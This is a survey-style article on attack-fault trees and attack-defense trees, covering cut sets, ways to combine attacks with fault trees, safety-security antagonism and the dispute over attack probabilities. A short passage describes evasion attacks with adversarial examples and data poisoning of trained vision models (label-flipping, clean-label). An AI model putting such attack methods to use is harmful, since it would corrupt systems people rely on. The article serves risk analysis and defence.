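# Attack-Fault Trees and Attack-Defense Trees for Systems That Use Machine Learning

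## Fault trees, attack trees and learned components

An attack-fault tree is a diagram of the ways that accidents, deliberate attacks, or a combination of the two can cause one unwanted event in a technical system. It combines fault trees, which safety engineers have drawn since the early 1960s, with attack trees, which security analysts adapted from fault trees about thirty years later. An attack-defense tree is an attack tree with added nodes for the measures that block attacks. Analysts have applied trees that cover both accidents and attacks to oil pipelines, chemical plants, cruise control systems and drones, mostly to find weak points in a design.

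Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, define safety as the absence of unintended failures and security as the absence of malicious attacks. Both can lead to the same harm, as when a drone falls on someone because a rotor broke or because an intruder flooded its network with traffic. But the different causes need different remedies, which can conflict. Kolb and colleagues' recurring example is a door, which keeps burglars out when locked but is then a danger in a fire. A fire officer and a locksmith working separately would each give sound advice about the door, but their advice would conflict.

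### Fault trees

According to *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021), Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the fault tree in 1961 to study ballistic missiles. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* credits Bell with the idea and gives contractors on the Minuteman missile rules for applying it. Boeing wanted to know the probability that a missile would launch without an order, and which failures contributed most to it.

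The plan's sample tree splits an inadvertent launch into three branches. A fault in the command signals can start the launch sequence from the beginning. Random failures can trigger the launch events directly, without the sequence. Random failures can also complete the early steps, so a fault that enters the sequence halfway is enough to cause a launch. The plan told contractors to assume that failures occur at random in a properly connected and operated system. This assumption is reasonable for relays and cables, but it excludes a person who is trying to launch the missile.

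The procedure has changed little since. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes it as deductive. The analyst starts from the hazard, called the top event, and works backward to its necessary and sufficient causes. Every event either happens or does not. The analyst stops at causes that need no further division, which for Boeing was the level where engineers could readily substantiate a probability. The handbook warns that a fault tree covers only one top event and the faults leading to it that the analyst judged realistic. If nobody thought of a fault, the tree does not show that it is missing.

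### Attack trees

In 1991 Weiss published threat logic trees, the first graphical models of attacks, with an example about gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace the idea to fault trees, which Weiss's diagrams resemble. They also note that Salter and colleagues used the name "attack tree" in 1998, although people often credit it to a 1999 magazine article.

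*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as its example. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, an open safe. The four branches below it are picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, and installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination has its own branches. One of them, eavesdropping, requires the owner to say the combination aloud while the attacker is listening. Schneier marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upward to the root. In his sample tree, two attacks remain possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

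Schneier adds that the analyst must know who the attackers are. Organised criminals will pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe anyone, so the branches that matter depend on the attacker. He recommends building a tree by listing every attack one can think of, giving the result to someone else, and repeating the process, possibly for months. The analyst may still miss an attack, a weakness NASA also acknowledges in fault trees.

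### Gates, cut sets and shared leaves

Both diagrams have a root at the top and leaves at the bottom, where the analyst stopped dividing events into smaller ones. A leaf that happens by accident is a basic component failure (BCF), and a leaf that happens because someone chooses to do it is a basic attack step (BAS). Gates connect the leaves to the root. The event at an AND gate occurs when all the events directly below it occur, and the event at an OR gate occurs when at least one of them does. Some other gates are shorthand for combinations of these. For example, "at least two of these three sensors fail" is an OR over the three possible pairs, with an AND for each pair.

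Budde and colleagues work through a small case, a wooden gate of the kind that hangs on hinges. It breaks if the planks rot (*a*), or if the hinges rust, which takes iron hinges (*b*), a humid environment (*c*) and enough time (*d*). As a formula:

$$f = a \lor (b \land c \land d)$$

This is the tree's structure function. It takes any set of leaves and returns true if those leaves together cause the top event. It returns true for {*a*, *c*}, rotten planks and damp air, because rotten planks alone are enough, and false for {*b*, *c*}. It returns true for nine of the 16 possible sets: the eight that contain *a*, and {*b*, *c*, *d*}.

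Nobody needs to read all nine. A minimal cut set is a set of leaves that together cause the top event and from which no leaf can drop out. This tree has two:

- {*a*}
- {*b*, *c*, *d*}

Each of the other seven sets is one of these two with unnecessary leaves added. The two sets are enough to determine all nine because static trees, in which the order of events does not matter, are coherent, which means that if a set of leaves causes the top event, adding another leaf never prevents it. The minimal cut sets therefore determine the whole structure function.

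Minimal cut sets are also directly useful to engineers. A minimal cut set with one member is a single failure that brings down the system by itself, and NASA treats such failures as weak links and the natural target for upgrades. A set of identical parts, such as several valves of the same type, is also suspect because one manufacturing defect could disable all of them and cancel the redundancy. The number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, so analysts sometimes compute only the small ones.

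Most of these "trees" are not trees in the mathematician's sense, where every node except the root has exactly one parent. Real systems share parts. Take two pumps, each with its own motor, both on one power supply, and let the top event be the loss of both pumps. The first pump stops if its motor fails (*x*) or the supply does (*y*), and the second stops if the supply fails or its own motor does (*z*):

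$$f = (x \lor y) \land (y \lor z)$$

The leaf *y* is now an input to two gates. The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its lines have a direction, a node may have several parents, and no path returns to the node where it started. Such a path would make an event one of its own causes, which is impossible. The minimal cut sets are {*y*} and {*x*, *z*}, so the power supply is a single point of failure even though there are two pumps.

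Sharing also affects the probability calculation. Suppose the three leaves are independent and each has a probability of 0.1. The probability of losing both pumps is then 0.109. An analyst who draws the supply twice and treats the two copies as independent gets 0.036, about a third of the correct figure. Handling shared nodes correctly can take more computing time. On proper trees, most algorithms take time proportional to the number of nodes, as Kordy and colleagues point out, while on directed acyclic graphs the time can in theory grow exponentially.

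### The same object with different leaves

The wooden gate has a burglar's version. An intruder gets through by cracking the planks (*a*), or by dislodging the hinges, which takes a fragile alloy (*b*), a crowbar (*c*) and enough strength (*d*). The formula is the one for rot and rust, unchanged. (The fragile alloy is a fact about the hinges and nothing the intruder does, so even this tiny attack tree has a leaf that is not really an attack step.)

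Budde and colleagues generalise from this by defining a logical-decomposition tree, which has a finite set of nodes, a label on each node (AND, OR or leaf) and a set of children for each node. The graph must be connected and acyclic with a single root, and the nodes labelled as leaves must be exactly those without children. Every static fault tree and every static attack tree fits this definition. They define the meaning of a tree as its collection of minimal cut sets, again in the same way for both kinds of tree. Static fault trees and static attack trees are therefore mathematically the same, and differ only in what the leaves stand for.

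The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful. A program that finds the minimal cut sets of a fault tree will also find the minimal attacks in an attack tree, and it will run just as well on a diagram that has both kinds of leaf. The equivalence is only structural, because attacks and failures require different calculations once analysts assign probabilities, costs or times to the leaves.

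### Attack-fault trees

*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) defines an attack-fault tree as a directed acyclic graph with one root, whose inner nodes are AND or OR gates and whose leaves are either attack steps or basic failures. Its structure function takes two lists of zeros and ones. The list *x* records which basic failures have occurred, which nobody chooses, and *y* records which attack steps the attacker has chosen to carry out. Each leaf takes its value from the matching list. An OR gate has the value 1 if any of its children does, and an AND gate has the value 1 if all of them do. If the root has the value 1, the system is compromised.

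His example is a bank robbery. The robber needs the alarm off and the vault open. The alarm is off if the robber hacks it or if the power is out, either by accident or as part of the attack. The vault is open if the robber cracks it or someone has left it open by mistake. There are three ways for the alarm to be off and two for the vault to be open, so the tree has six minimal cut sets.

| Why the alarm is off | Why the vault is open | Leaves involved |
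|---|---|---|
| Robber hacks it | Robber cracks it | Attack steps only |
| Robber cuts the power | Robber cracks it | Attack steps only |
| Robber hacks it | Someone left it open | Both kinds |
| Robber cuts the power | Someone left it open | Both kinds |
| Power fails by accident | Robber cracks it | Both kinds |
| Power fails by accident | Someone left it open | Basic failures only |

A security analyst who models only attacks will find the first two rows, and a safety engineer who models only accidents will find the last. The three in the middle appear in neither analyst's tree, and placing the two trees side by side does not produce them, which is the basic reason to build a joint tree. The last row is a little odd because a bank with a dead alarm and an open vault has not been robbed until somebody takes the money. The tree omits that final act, so its top event is better read as "the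 bank is open to robbery".

An analyst can also build a joint tree by attaching an attack tree to an existing fault tree. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) start with a fault tree for a drone that crashes into a person. A damaged rotor or a loss of control can cause the crash, and a miscalculation or lost messages can cause the loss of control. They attach an attack tree for flooding the network to the lost messages event. To flood the network, the attacker must identify the receiving components and generate the traffic.

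### Learned components

A tree can treat a rotor as either damaged or undamaged, but a learned component is harder to describe that way. Its behaviour comes from training on data, rather than from instructions that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. A typical example is the object detector that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates two stages in the life of such a model. In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. In supervised learning, the usual method for detectors, the training examples are labelled with the right answers. In the deployment stage, the model makes predictions about new, unlabelled data. A detector can run exactly as its developers built it, on fault-free hardware, and still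 be wrong about a particular image.

In an evasion attack, which takes place in the deployment stage, the attacker alters an input so that the trained model makes a wrong prediction. NIST calls the altered input an adversarial example. It stays similar to the original by some measure of distance, often so similar that people see no difference, but the model's prediction changes to one that the attacker wants. In a well-known case, a vision system classifies an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack doesn't change the model, which would still classify an unaltered sign as it did before.

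Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, notes that the effects on the model can therefore last. The attacker injects, deletes or alters training examples. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as an optimisation under a budget, in which the attacker tries to make the trained model as wrong as possible, either overall or on chosen inputs, while changing so little that the data still passes validation checks. A label-flipping attack changes the labels of training examples. A clean-label attack is harder to spot because it alters the examples but leaves their labels correct.

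NIST's catalogue of attacks excludes ordinary inaccuracy, and classical fault trees do not model attackers. But a detector that misses a pedestrian produces the same wrong output whether the cause was chance, poor training or tampering. An analyst who adds the detector to an attack-fault tree has to decide which leaves to give it and what numbers, if any, to assign to them.

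## The first ways of putting attacks into fault trees

Attack trees borrowed little from fault trees beyond the AND and OR gates. In *Fault trees for security system design and analysis*, Brooke and Paige (2003) added three more gates from safety engineering: a priority AND, whose inputs must occur in a set order; an exclusive OR; and an inhibit gate, which passes an event on only under a stated condition. They also adopted the rules for drawing fault trees. Under the "no miracle" rule, for example, the analyst may not assume that a lucky malfunction will stop a fault from spreading. Kordy and colleagues describe the finished tree as an "attack handbook", because it records how events combine to break a system.

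Brooke and Paige wrote that in computer security "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events", so they recommended using the tree to learn how a system fails rather than to calculate probabilities. They tried the method only on a toy example, and they used it to study attacks without connecting them to an existing safety analysis.

### Attack trees below a fault tree's leaves

Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian (2009), in *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees*, did make that connection, and they did use probabilities. They had in mind the control systems of critical infrastructure, where networked computers had given attackers a way to cause physical failures. Their method extends a fault tree that safety engineers have already drawn:

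1. Go through the basic failures and pick out those that an attacker could cause on purpose.
2. Make each of these failures the goal of its own attack tree.
3. Join the two causes with an OR gate, so that the event occurs if the component fails by itself or if the attack succeeds.
4. Give every leaf a probability and calculate upward to the top event.

Suppose a valve has a probability of 0.01 of sticking by accident, and an attacker has an independent probability of 0.05 of jamming it. The OR gate gives a combined probability of 0.01 + 0.05 − (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.0595. The fault tree above the valve keeps its structure but uses 0.0595 instead of 0.01. Ordinary fault tree software can do the calculation.

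Nai Fovino and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant that releases a toxic substance. Their tree has eight gates and covers the accidents and attacks that could lead to the release. Kordy and colleagues point out that the paper gives general formulas for independent and mutually exclusive events but never puts numbers into them. The example is therefore evidence that attacks fit into a plant's fault tree, but not that anyone can find good probabilities for them. The method's inventors acknowledge that it also leaves out time.

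Such a tree cannot show an accidental failure making an attack possible, because attack trees hang below the leaves of the fault tree and nothing from the fault tree hangs below an attack step. For example, the analyst can include a burglar who breaks a lock, but not one who waits for the lock to break by itself and then walks in.

The top event also remains the one the safety engineers chose. This works for modeling an attacker who wants to shut down a factory for ransom. But Kolb and colleagues note that attackers often cause a safety failure as a step toward something else, such as setting off a fire alarm to unlock doors before a theft. The tree leaves out the theft. They suggest adding another attack tree that continues from the failure.

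### Component trees, states, countermeasures and bow-ties

Component fault trees remove the restriction on direction. Each one describes one part of a system, such as an antenna, and passes that part's failures to other parts through ports, so engineers can build a large tree from small ones. In *Combination of Safety and Security Analysis* (2013), Steiner and Liggesmeyer added attacks to these trees as ordinary leaves, which can go under any gate. They looked for places to add attacks much as Nai Fovino and colleagues did, using a standard checklist of threats such as spoofing, tampering and denial of service. They rated attacks as low, medium or high because attack probabilities are usually unavailable.

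Their example is an adaptive cruise control system, with a crash into the car in front as the top event. They found 82 minimal cut sets, of which 68 are pairs. Of these pairs, 26 contain only accidents, 12 contain only attacks, and 30 combine an accident with an attack. The paper counts 14 single-event sets but then divides them into two accidents and 14 attacks, which makes 16. A false velocity reading from the front antenna, whether accidental or caused by tampering, can cause the crash by itself. A false distance reading cannot, because the car also measures the distance with its own sensor.

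Steiner and Liggesmeyer worry most about the cut sets that contain only attacks, since attackers' tools become cheaper and easier to get. They propose adding a component that would also have to fail by accident for the crash to happen. A crash by this route can then be no more probable than that failure, provided that the attacker cannot cause the failure too. Kolb and colleagues object that merging the two kinds of leaf prevents any study of how safety and security interact. Sorting the cut sets by kind of leaf answers part of the objection, but it still doesn't show when a remedy for a safety problem makes a security problem worse, or the reverse.

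State/event fault trees put a small state diagram inside a component, in the form of a Petri net, where tokens move between places to show the current state. A door might be locked or unlocked, and events move it between these states after a fixed or random delay, or when something else triggers them. The tree's gates can take both states and events as inputs. *Modeling and Analysis of Safety-Critical Cyber Physical Systems using State/Event Fault Trees* (2013) applies these trees to a tyre pressure monitor. Kolb and colleagues found that attack steps in these trees cannot depend on the parts of the model that describe safety.

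*Aligning Cyber-Physical System Safety and Security* (2015) introduced the failure-attack-countermeasure graph, which engineers build in four steps. They import the fault trees, add safety countermeasures, attach attack trees to the failures that attacks could cause, and add security countermeasures. The graph is meant partly to help safety and security teams coordinate their work. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that industrial plants follow one standard for safety and another for security, and that a shared graph helps the two teams find duplicated, missing or inconsistent countermeasures. The 2015 paper does not analyse the graph, which again shows only how attacks influence failures.

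A bow-tie diagram has a hazardous event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and a tree of its consequences on the right. Attack-tree bow-ties (2018) attach attack trees to the leaves on the left, which makes the left half the same as Nai Fovino and colleagues' tree. Barriers are AND gates, since a failure gets past a barrier only if the barrier also fails. *A new approach that considers cyber security within industrial risk analysis* presents an early version and applies it to a chemical facility. It gives each scenario two separate likelihoods, one for safety and one for security.

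### The locked door

Kolb and colleagues compared these formalisms by using each one, wherever they could, to model their door that should be unlocked in a fire but locked against burglars. In a version without forced entry, let *r* stand for a fire, *b* for a burglar who tries the door, and *l* for a locked door. The top event, harm of either kind, has this structure function, where ¬ means "not":

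$$f = (r \land l) \lor (b \land \lnot l)$$

The set {*b*} causes the top event because the burglar finds the door unlocked, but adding *l* to the set prevents it because the lock keeps the burglar out. In a coherent tree, adding a leaf to a set never prevents the top event, so no arrangement of AND and OR gates over these three leaves can express the locked door.

An analyst might try to get around this by drawing "locked" and "unlocked" as two separate leaves. But the tree would then allow the door to be both at once, or neither, and it would suggest an impossible remedy, which is to eliminate both. Suppose that the probability of a fire is 0.01, that of a burglar is 0.1, and the door is locked with probability *p*, all independent. With a single leaf for the lock, the probability of harm is

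$$0.01p + 0.1(1-p)$$

This falls from 0.1 if the door is never locked to 0.01 if it is always locked, and it cannot reach zero. With two separate leaves, an analyst could set both probabilities to zero and conclude that the house was safe. Even with the correct formula, locking the door looks better only because a burglary and a death in a fire count as the same event. A bow-tie can separate them on its right-hand side, where Kolb and colleagues draw fire and burglary separately and ask whether there was another escape route or a locked inner door.

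### Four interactions between safety and security

The conflict over the door is one of four interactions that Kolb and colleagues take from an earlier survey by Kriaa and colleagues. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues, in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, define them in terms of requirements and protective measures:

- Antagonism means that safety and security requirements or measures conflict, as they do over the lock.
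- Conditional dependency means that one is a precondition for the other. A lock provides security only if it doesn't break when someone turns the key.
- Mutual reinforcement means that meeting one kind of requirement helps with the other. A fire door slows the spread of a fire and is also harder to break down.
- Independence means that there is no interaction.

Antagonism also occurs outside teaching examples. Sun and colleagues mention a European luxury car that unlocks its doors after rolling over in an accident, which also makes it easier to break into. They also point out that a login step on a safety-critical control keeps intruders out but delays the operator in an emergency.

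Kolb and colleagues redefined the four interactions for trees, which concern unwanted events instead of requirements. An event *B* is conditionally dependent on *A* if *A* is enough to cause *B*. *A* reinforces *B* if every cut set that contains *B* also contains *A*. This must mean minimal cut sets, since *B* can be added to any cut set. The reinforcement is mutual if the reverse also holds, as when *A* and *B* feed only into the same AND gate, where preventing either one prevents the gate's output event. Two events are independent if the probability of both occurring is the product of their separate probabilities and neither reinforces the other.

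Their definition of antagonism is less successful. Events *A* and *B* are antagonistic with respect to *C* if at least one of them always occurs because of *C*. For the door, *A* is being locked in during a fire, *B* is a burglar walking in, and *C* is the state of the lock. The definition fits the door only when there is both a fire and a burglar. On most nights there is neither, so neither event occurs, whatever the state of the lock.

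A formalism can express antagonism only if it lets the same fact have opposite effects. The table lists the device for doing this that Kolb and colleagues identify in each tree formalism. Two of the formalisms, dynamic attack-fault trees and Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMPs), can also represent the order of events. The leaves of a BDMP are small random processes that other parts of the tree can switch on.

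| Formalism | Device for antagonism | Dependence between attacks and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree with attack trees below its leaves | An added NOT gate | Failures on attacks only |
| Component fault tree | An added NOT gate | Both directions |
| State/event fault tree | A component that can be in only one state at a time | Failures on attacks only |
| Failure-attack-countermeasure graph | An added NOT gate | Failures on attacks only |
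| Attack-tree bow-tie | An added NOT gate | Failures on attacks only |
| Dynamic attack-fault tree | Two leaves, each with probability 0 while the other is active | Both directions |
| BDMP | Two leaves that share a Petri net and respond to opposite states | Both directions |

A NOT gate is easy to add, but it makes the tree lose coherence, so the minimal cut sets are no longer guaranteed to determine the whole structure function. For the locked door, the smallest sets that cause harm are {*b*} and {*r*, *l*}. An analyst who assumed that every set containing one of these also causes harm would wrongly include {*b*, *l*}, where the burglar is outside a locked door.

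### What the surveys found

Kolb and colleagues drew their list of fourteen formalisms from 4,997 search results, covering work published up to 2020. Seven of the fourteen combine fault trees with attack trees. None of the fourteen has a construct made specifically for the interaction between safety and security. Their inventors merged existing formalisms, kept the existing operators, and proposed no new measures of the interaction. Only five can express all four interactions: dynamic attack-fault trees, BDMPs, Bayesian networks (graphs of events linked by conditional probabilities), and the specification languages Alloy and Event-B. Most of the case studies were small, and the largest attack-fault tree had 24 gates.

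Even if a NOT gate can replace the missing construct, an analyst draws one only after noticing the conflict. Kolb and colleagues' Event-B model of the door shows how a formalism can help to find such a conflict. They wrote one rule that the door must be open during a fire and another that it must be closed during a burglary. As they refined the model, they found that both rules could hold only if a fire and a burglary never happened at the same time, which nobody can guarantee. Event-B, however, does not calculate probabilities.

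Stoelinga and colleagues also report that no formalism has a special construct, but their comparison of ten formalisms is an earlier stage of the same survey, so it adds no independent support. The 2024 survey by Sun and colleagues is a better check. They sort methods for industrial systems by the four interactions, and find plenty of work on mutual reinforcement but only a little on detecting or resolving antagonism. They judge that several methods presented as handling contradictions are not really designed to resolve them.

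It does identify three methods that address contradictions directly. One, from 2009, describes the requirements in the formal language Maude and searches for a model of the world that satisfies a pattern indicating a conflict. Another extends a hazard analysis method that studies unsafe control actions, and is also meant to reconcile the requirements. The third offers a broader definition of a contradiction and algorithms for finding one. So specialised methods for antagonism exist, and one of them is older than most of the formalisms that Kolb and colleagues compared. But all three look for contradictions between requirements, and none supplies a new gate for fault trees or attack trees, so Kolb and colleagues' finding still holds for trees.

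## Why an attack cannot be counted like a random failure

Fault trees usually give each leaf a probability of failing within the mission time, the period for which the system has to work. If the leaves are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, two rules are enough to calculate the top event of a proper tree:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

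The OR rule subtracts the product because adding the two probabilities counts twice the case where both events occur. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail. The car fails if its engine or its battery fails. With failure probabilities of 0.8 for the phone, 0.1 for the engine and 0.4 for the battery, the car fails with probability 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.46, and the trip fails with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368.

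Dang and colleagues call independence a standard assumption, reasoning that the gates capture all the dependencies. But the gates capture only the dependencies that the analyst has drawn. It is easy to draw a shared power supply, but harder to draw an attacker who studies the system, notices what its parts have in common and exploits it.

### Total and maximum probability

Attack trees usually keep the AND rule from fault trees and change the OR rule. In a fault tree, the OR gate gives the probability that at least one of its input events occurs, which suits components that all run at the same time and can all fail. An attacker with two ways into a building needs only one and will presumably take the more promising, so the OR gate in an attack tree takes the maximum of its input probabilities.

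Budde and colleagues show a tree that has the value 0.35 as an attack tree and 0.455 as a fault tree. An AND gate with one input of 0.7 and another from an OR gate over 0.5 and 0.3 reproduces both results:

- As an attack tree: 0.7 × max(0.5, 0.3) = 0.35
- As a fault tree: 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15) = 0.455

The gap between the two rules grows with the number of similarly likely branches. For ten independent branches with probability 0.1 each, the maximum is 0.1, while the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.65. If one branch is much more likely than the others, the choice of rule hardly matters. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) describes a thief who can get a PIN code by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by a two-step attack on encrypted transactions, with probability 0.95 × 0.01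 = 0.0095. The maximum is 0.07, and the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.079.

Budde and colleagues give two reasons for using the maximum: attack probabilities are very hard to know, and attackers save money by trying only the best option. The first reason is weak, because calculating the maximum also requires a probability for each leaf. The second holds for an attacker who gets only one attempt. But a thief who can't find the notebook may attack the encryption instead, and then the total of 0.079 is the right figure, provided the failed attempt hasn't raised the alarm. The maximum therefore underestimates the chance of success when an attacker persists or when several attackers try different methods.

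A joint tree can need both rules at the same gate. Suppose the valve sticks by accident with probability 0.01, and an attacker can choose between two ways of jamming it, which work with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03. The attacker chooses the first, so the maximum rule applies between the two attacks. The accident can happen whatever the attacker chooses, so the total rule applies between accident and attack, which gives 0.0595. The total rule alone would give 0.088, and the maximum alone 0.05. Stoelinga and colleagues found that none of the analysis methods for the six combinations of attack trees and fault trees in their survey accounted for this difference. They called for two kinds of OR gate.

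Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg instead assigns probabilities only to leaves that represent basic failures. A leaf that represents an attack step has a cost, and the step always succeeds if the attacker pays it. If an attack might not work, the analyst replaces its leaf with an AND gate over two leaves, one for the attacker's decision to try and one for a chance event whose outcome the attacker cannot see beforehand. The probability then describes only whether the attempt works, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how likely the attacker is to make it.

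### How attacks break independence

Suppose a controller fails only if all of its identical channels fail. If it has two channels and each fails at random with probability 0.1, independently of the other, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose instead that an attacker has a probability of 0.1 of finding an exploit, a way to use a flaw in the channels' software. An exploit that works on one channel works on the other, so both fail with probability 0.1, ten times as high. A third identical channel would reduce the probability of total failure to 0.001 for random failures but leave it at 0.1 for the attack.

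The analyst can represent this by drawing the exploit as one leaf under both channels, like the power supply that two pumps shared. Safety engineers already look for such shared causes, but so do attackers, who may pick a target because one step defeats all its redundancy, as in an attack on several sensors at once.

An attacker can also wait for a failure before attacking. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives the example of a system that stops if either of two components goes down. A component goes down only if it fails randomly, which has probability 0.5, and the attacker also attacks it, which costs 10. An attacker who has to act before seeing any failures can attack one component, at a cost of 10 and with a success probability of 0.5, or both, at a cost of 20 and with a success probability of 0.75. These options lie on a Pareto front, where a higher success probability costs more. An attacker who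 can see the failures first will attack one failed component if there is one, and otherwise do nothing. This also succeeds with probability 0.75, but it costs at most 10, and 7.5 on average.

The independence assumption gives a badly wrong answer here. Say that the waiting attacker picks the first component when both have failed. Someone who observed many such systems would see attacks on the first component in half of them and on the second in a quarter. An analyst who entered these frequencies as independent leaves would calculate

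$$1 - (1 - 0.5 \times 0.5)(1 - 0.5 \times 0.25) \approx 0.34$$

The true probability is 0.75. The observed frequencies are correct, but the calculation ignores the fact that the failures prompted the attacks.

Unlike random failures, attackers also move to another branch when a defender strengthens the one they were using. In the tree with the value 0.35, suppose the defender reduces the 0.5 branch to 0.1. The probability of the top event would fall to 0.07 if the attacker kept using that branch, but only to 0.21 if the attacker switched to the 0.3 branch.

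### The dispute over attack probabilities

Engineers can count how often pumps fail, but data on attacks are patchier. In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018), Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues note that analysts often have data for only some nodes, or for intermediate nodes instead of leaves, and that the data may be inconsistent. Their method lets the analyst enter values at any node. Stoelinga and colleagues think historical data have little value in security because hackers keep changing their targets and strategies.

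Pekaric and colleagues treat the probability of an attack as the likelihood that someone exploits a known vulnerability in the wild, which they estimate from published exploit prediction scores. They then model both attacks and failures as random events and calculate a mean time to failure. They acknowledge that attacks are intentional and adaptive, and that the scores fluctuate as patches appear or attackers' incentives change. Their exponential distributions cannot represent such changes because the rate is constant (the paper mistakenly says that it rises). They therefore use the result only as a "relative indicator" for comparing versions of a system. The comparison works if the errors are similar in every version.

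The case against attack probabilities comes mainly from a dispute about terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, report that the National Research Council set up a committee to review the methods at the department's request. In 2010 Ezell and four colleagues defended the use of probabilistic risk analysis for terrorism, including this formula:

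$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success given an attack}) \times \text{consequence}$$

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) set out to refute, with a series of examples, the claim that there is "no fundamental difference" between basing probabilities on current knowledge for terrorism and for natural or engineered systems.

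Some of the examples require the attacker to know the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and carry out the third. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had read it. A less confident attacker might copy the experts' first choice, which would make even a random ranking come true. Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both problems, but attackers can often see the defenses that result from it.

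Another of Brown and Cox's examples shows that secrecy does not help against a patient attacker. Suppose an attack's chance of success changes every day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker who strikes once it reaches 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who holds out for 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The probability of success given an attack therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, so an analyst cannot work it out from the system alone.

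In Brown and Cox's most detailed example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, A with a 0.3 chance of success or B with 0.6, and cares only about succeeding. Either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from each of them to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts B, so the defender spends the whole budget on defending against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 0.4 probability that it won't, and the attacker will try A instead. The table shows the expected deaths calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker prefers A if both attacks would work, and doesn't attack if neither would.

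| What the attacker can find out | Defend only A | Defend only B | Split the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending only B is best against an attacker who cannot learn anything decisive, and splitting the budget is best against the other two attackers. So the defender has to consider what the attacker might learn. This conclusion still relies on probabilities, since every figure in the table comes from them. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model the attacker's future information, but object to leaving it out.

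Another of their examples shows how relative indicators can mislead a defender. In an invented record of past attacks, attack B is easier than attack A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their attempts at A and in 10 of their 11 attempts at B. Ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% of their attempts at A and 10% at B. Yet A has the higher overall success rate, 505 of 1,100 attempts (46%) compared with 110 of 1,011 (11%) for B, because elite attackers made most of the attempts at A and only 11 of the attempts at B. A defender who relied on the overall rates would block A. If everyone then moved to B and each group kept its success rate there, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to about 49%.

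Here both the ranking and the absolute numbers are wrong. Exploit data could be misleading in a similar way, because attackers may have ignored a flaw only while an easier one was available. Pekaric and colleagues evaluated their method with expert surveys and timing experiments, which cannot show how often this problem would make a comparison wrong.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, quoted the letter and answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. A counterexample does disprove the claim of "no fundamental difference", but it does not show how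 often the formula produces bad recommendations. Analysts who lack the attacker's knowledge can still list what the attacker might know and give each possibility a probability, though they must then guess more numbers.

The empirical evidence in the exchange is about political forecasting. Brown and Cox say that experts did slightly worse than random guessing in research by Philip Tetlock. They also quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting crises. Naive models that relied heavily on past values came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy, but they missed every start and end of a conflict. Software exploitation is much more frequent than war, so analysts can check their forecasts against many more outcomes. An automated attack on every copy of a program is also much like a random hazard to the owner of one computer. Probabilities are hardest to defend when an attacker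 picks out one system and studies it.

### Working without a single attack probability

The simplest alternative is to report the probability of failure given an attack, without estimating how likely an attack is. For the valve, the analyst would report a failure probability of 0.01 without an attack and 0.0595 given an attempt to jam it. The second figure still depends on the probability that the attempt succeeds, so the patient attacker remains a problem.

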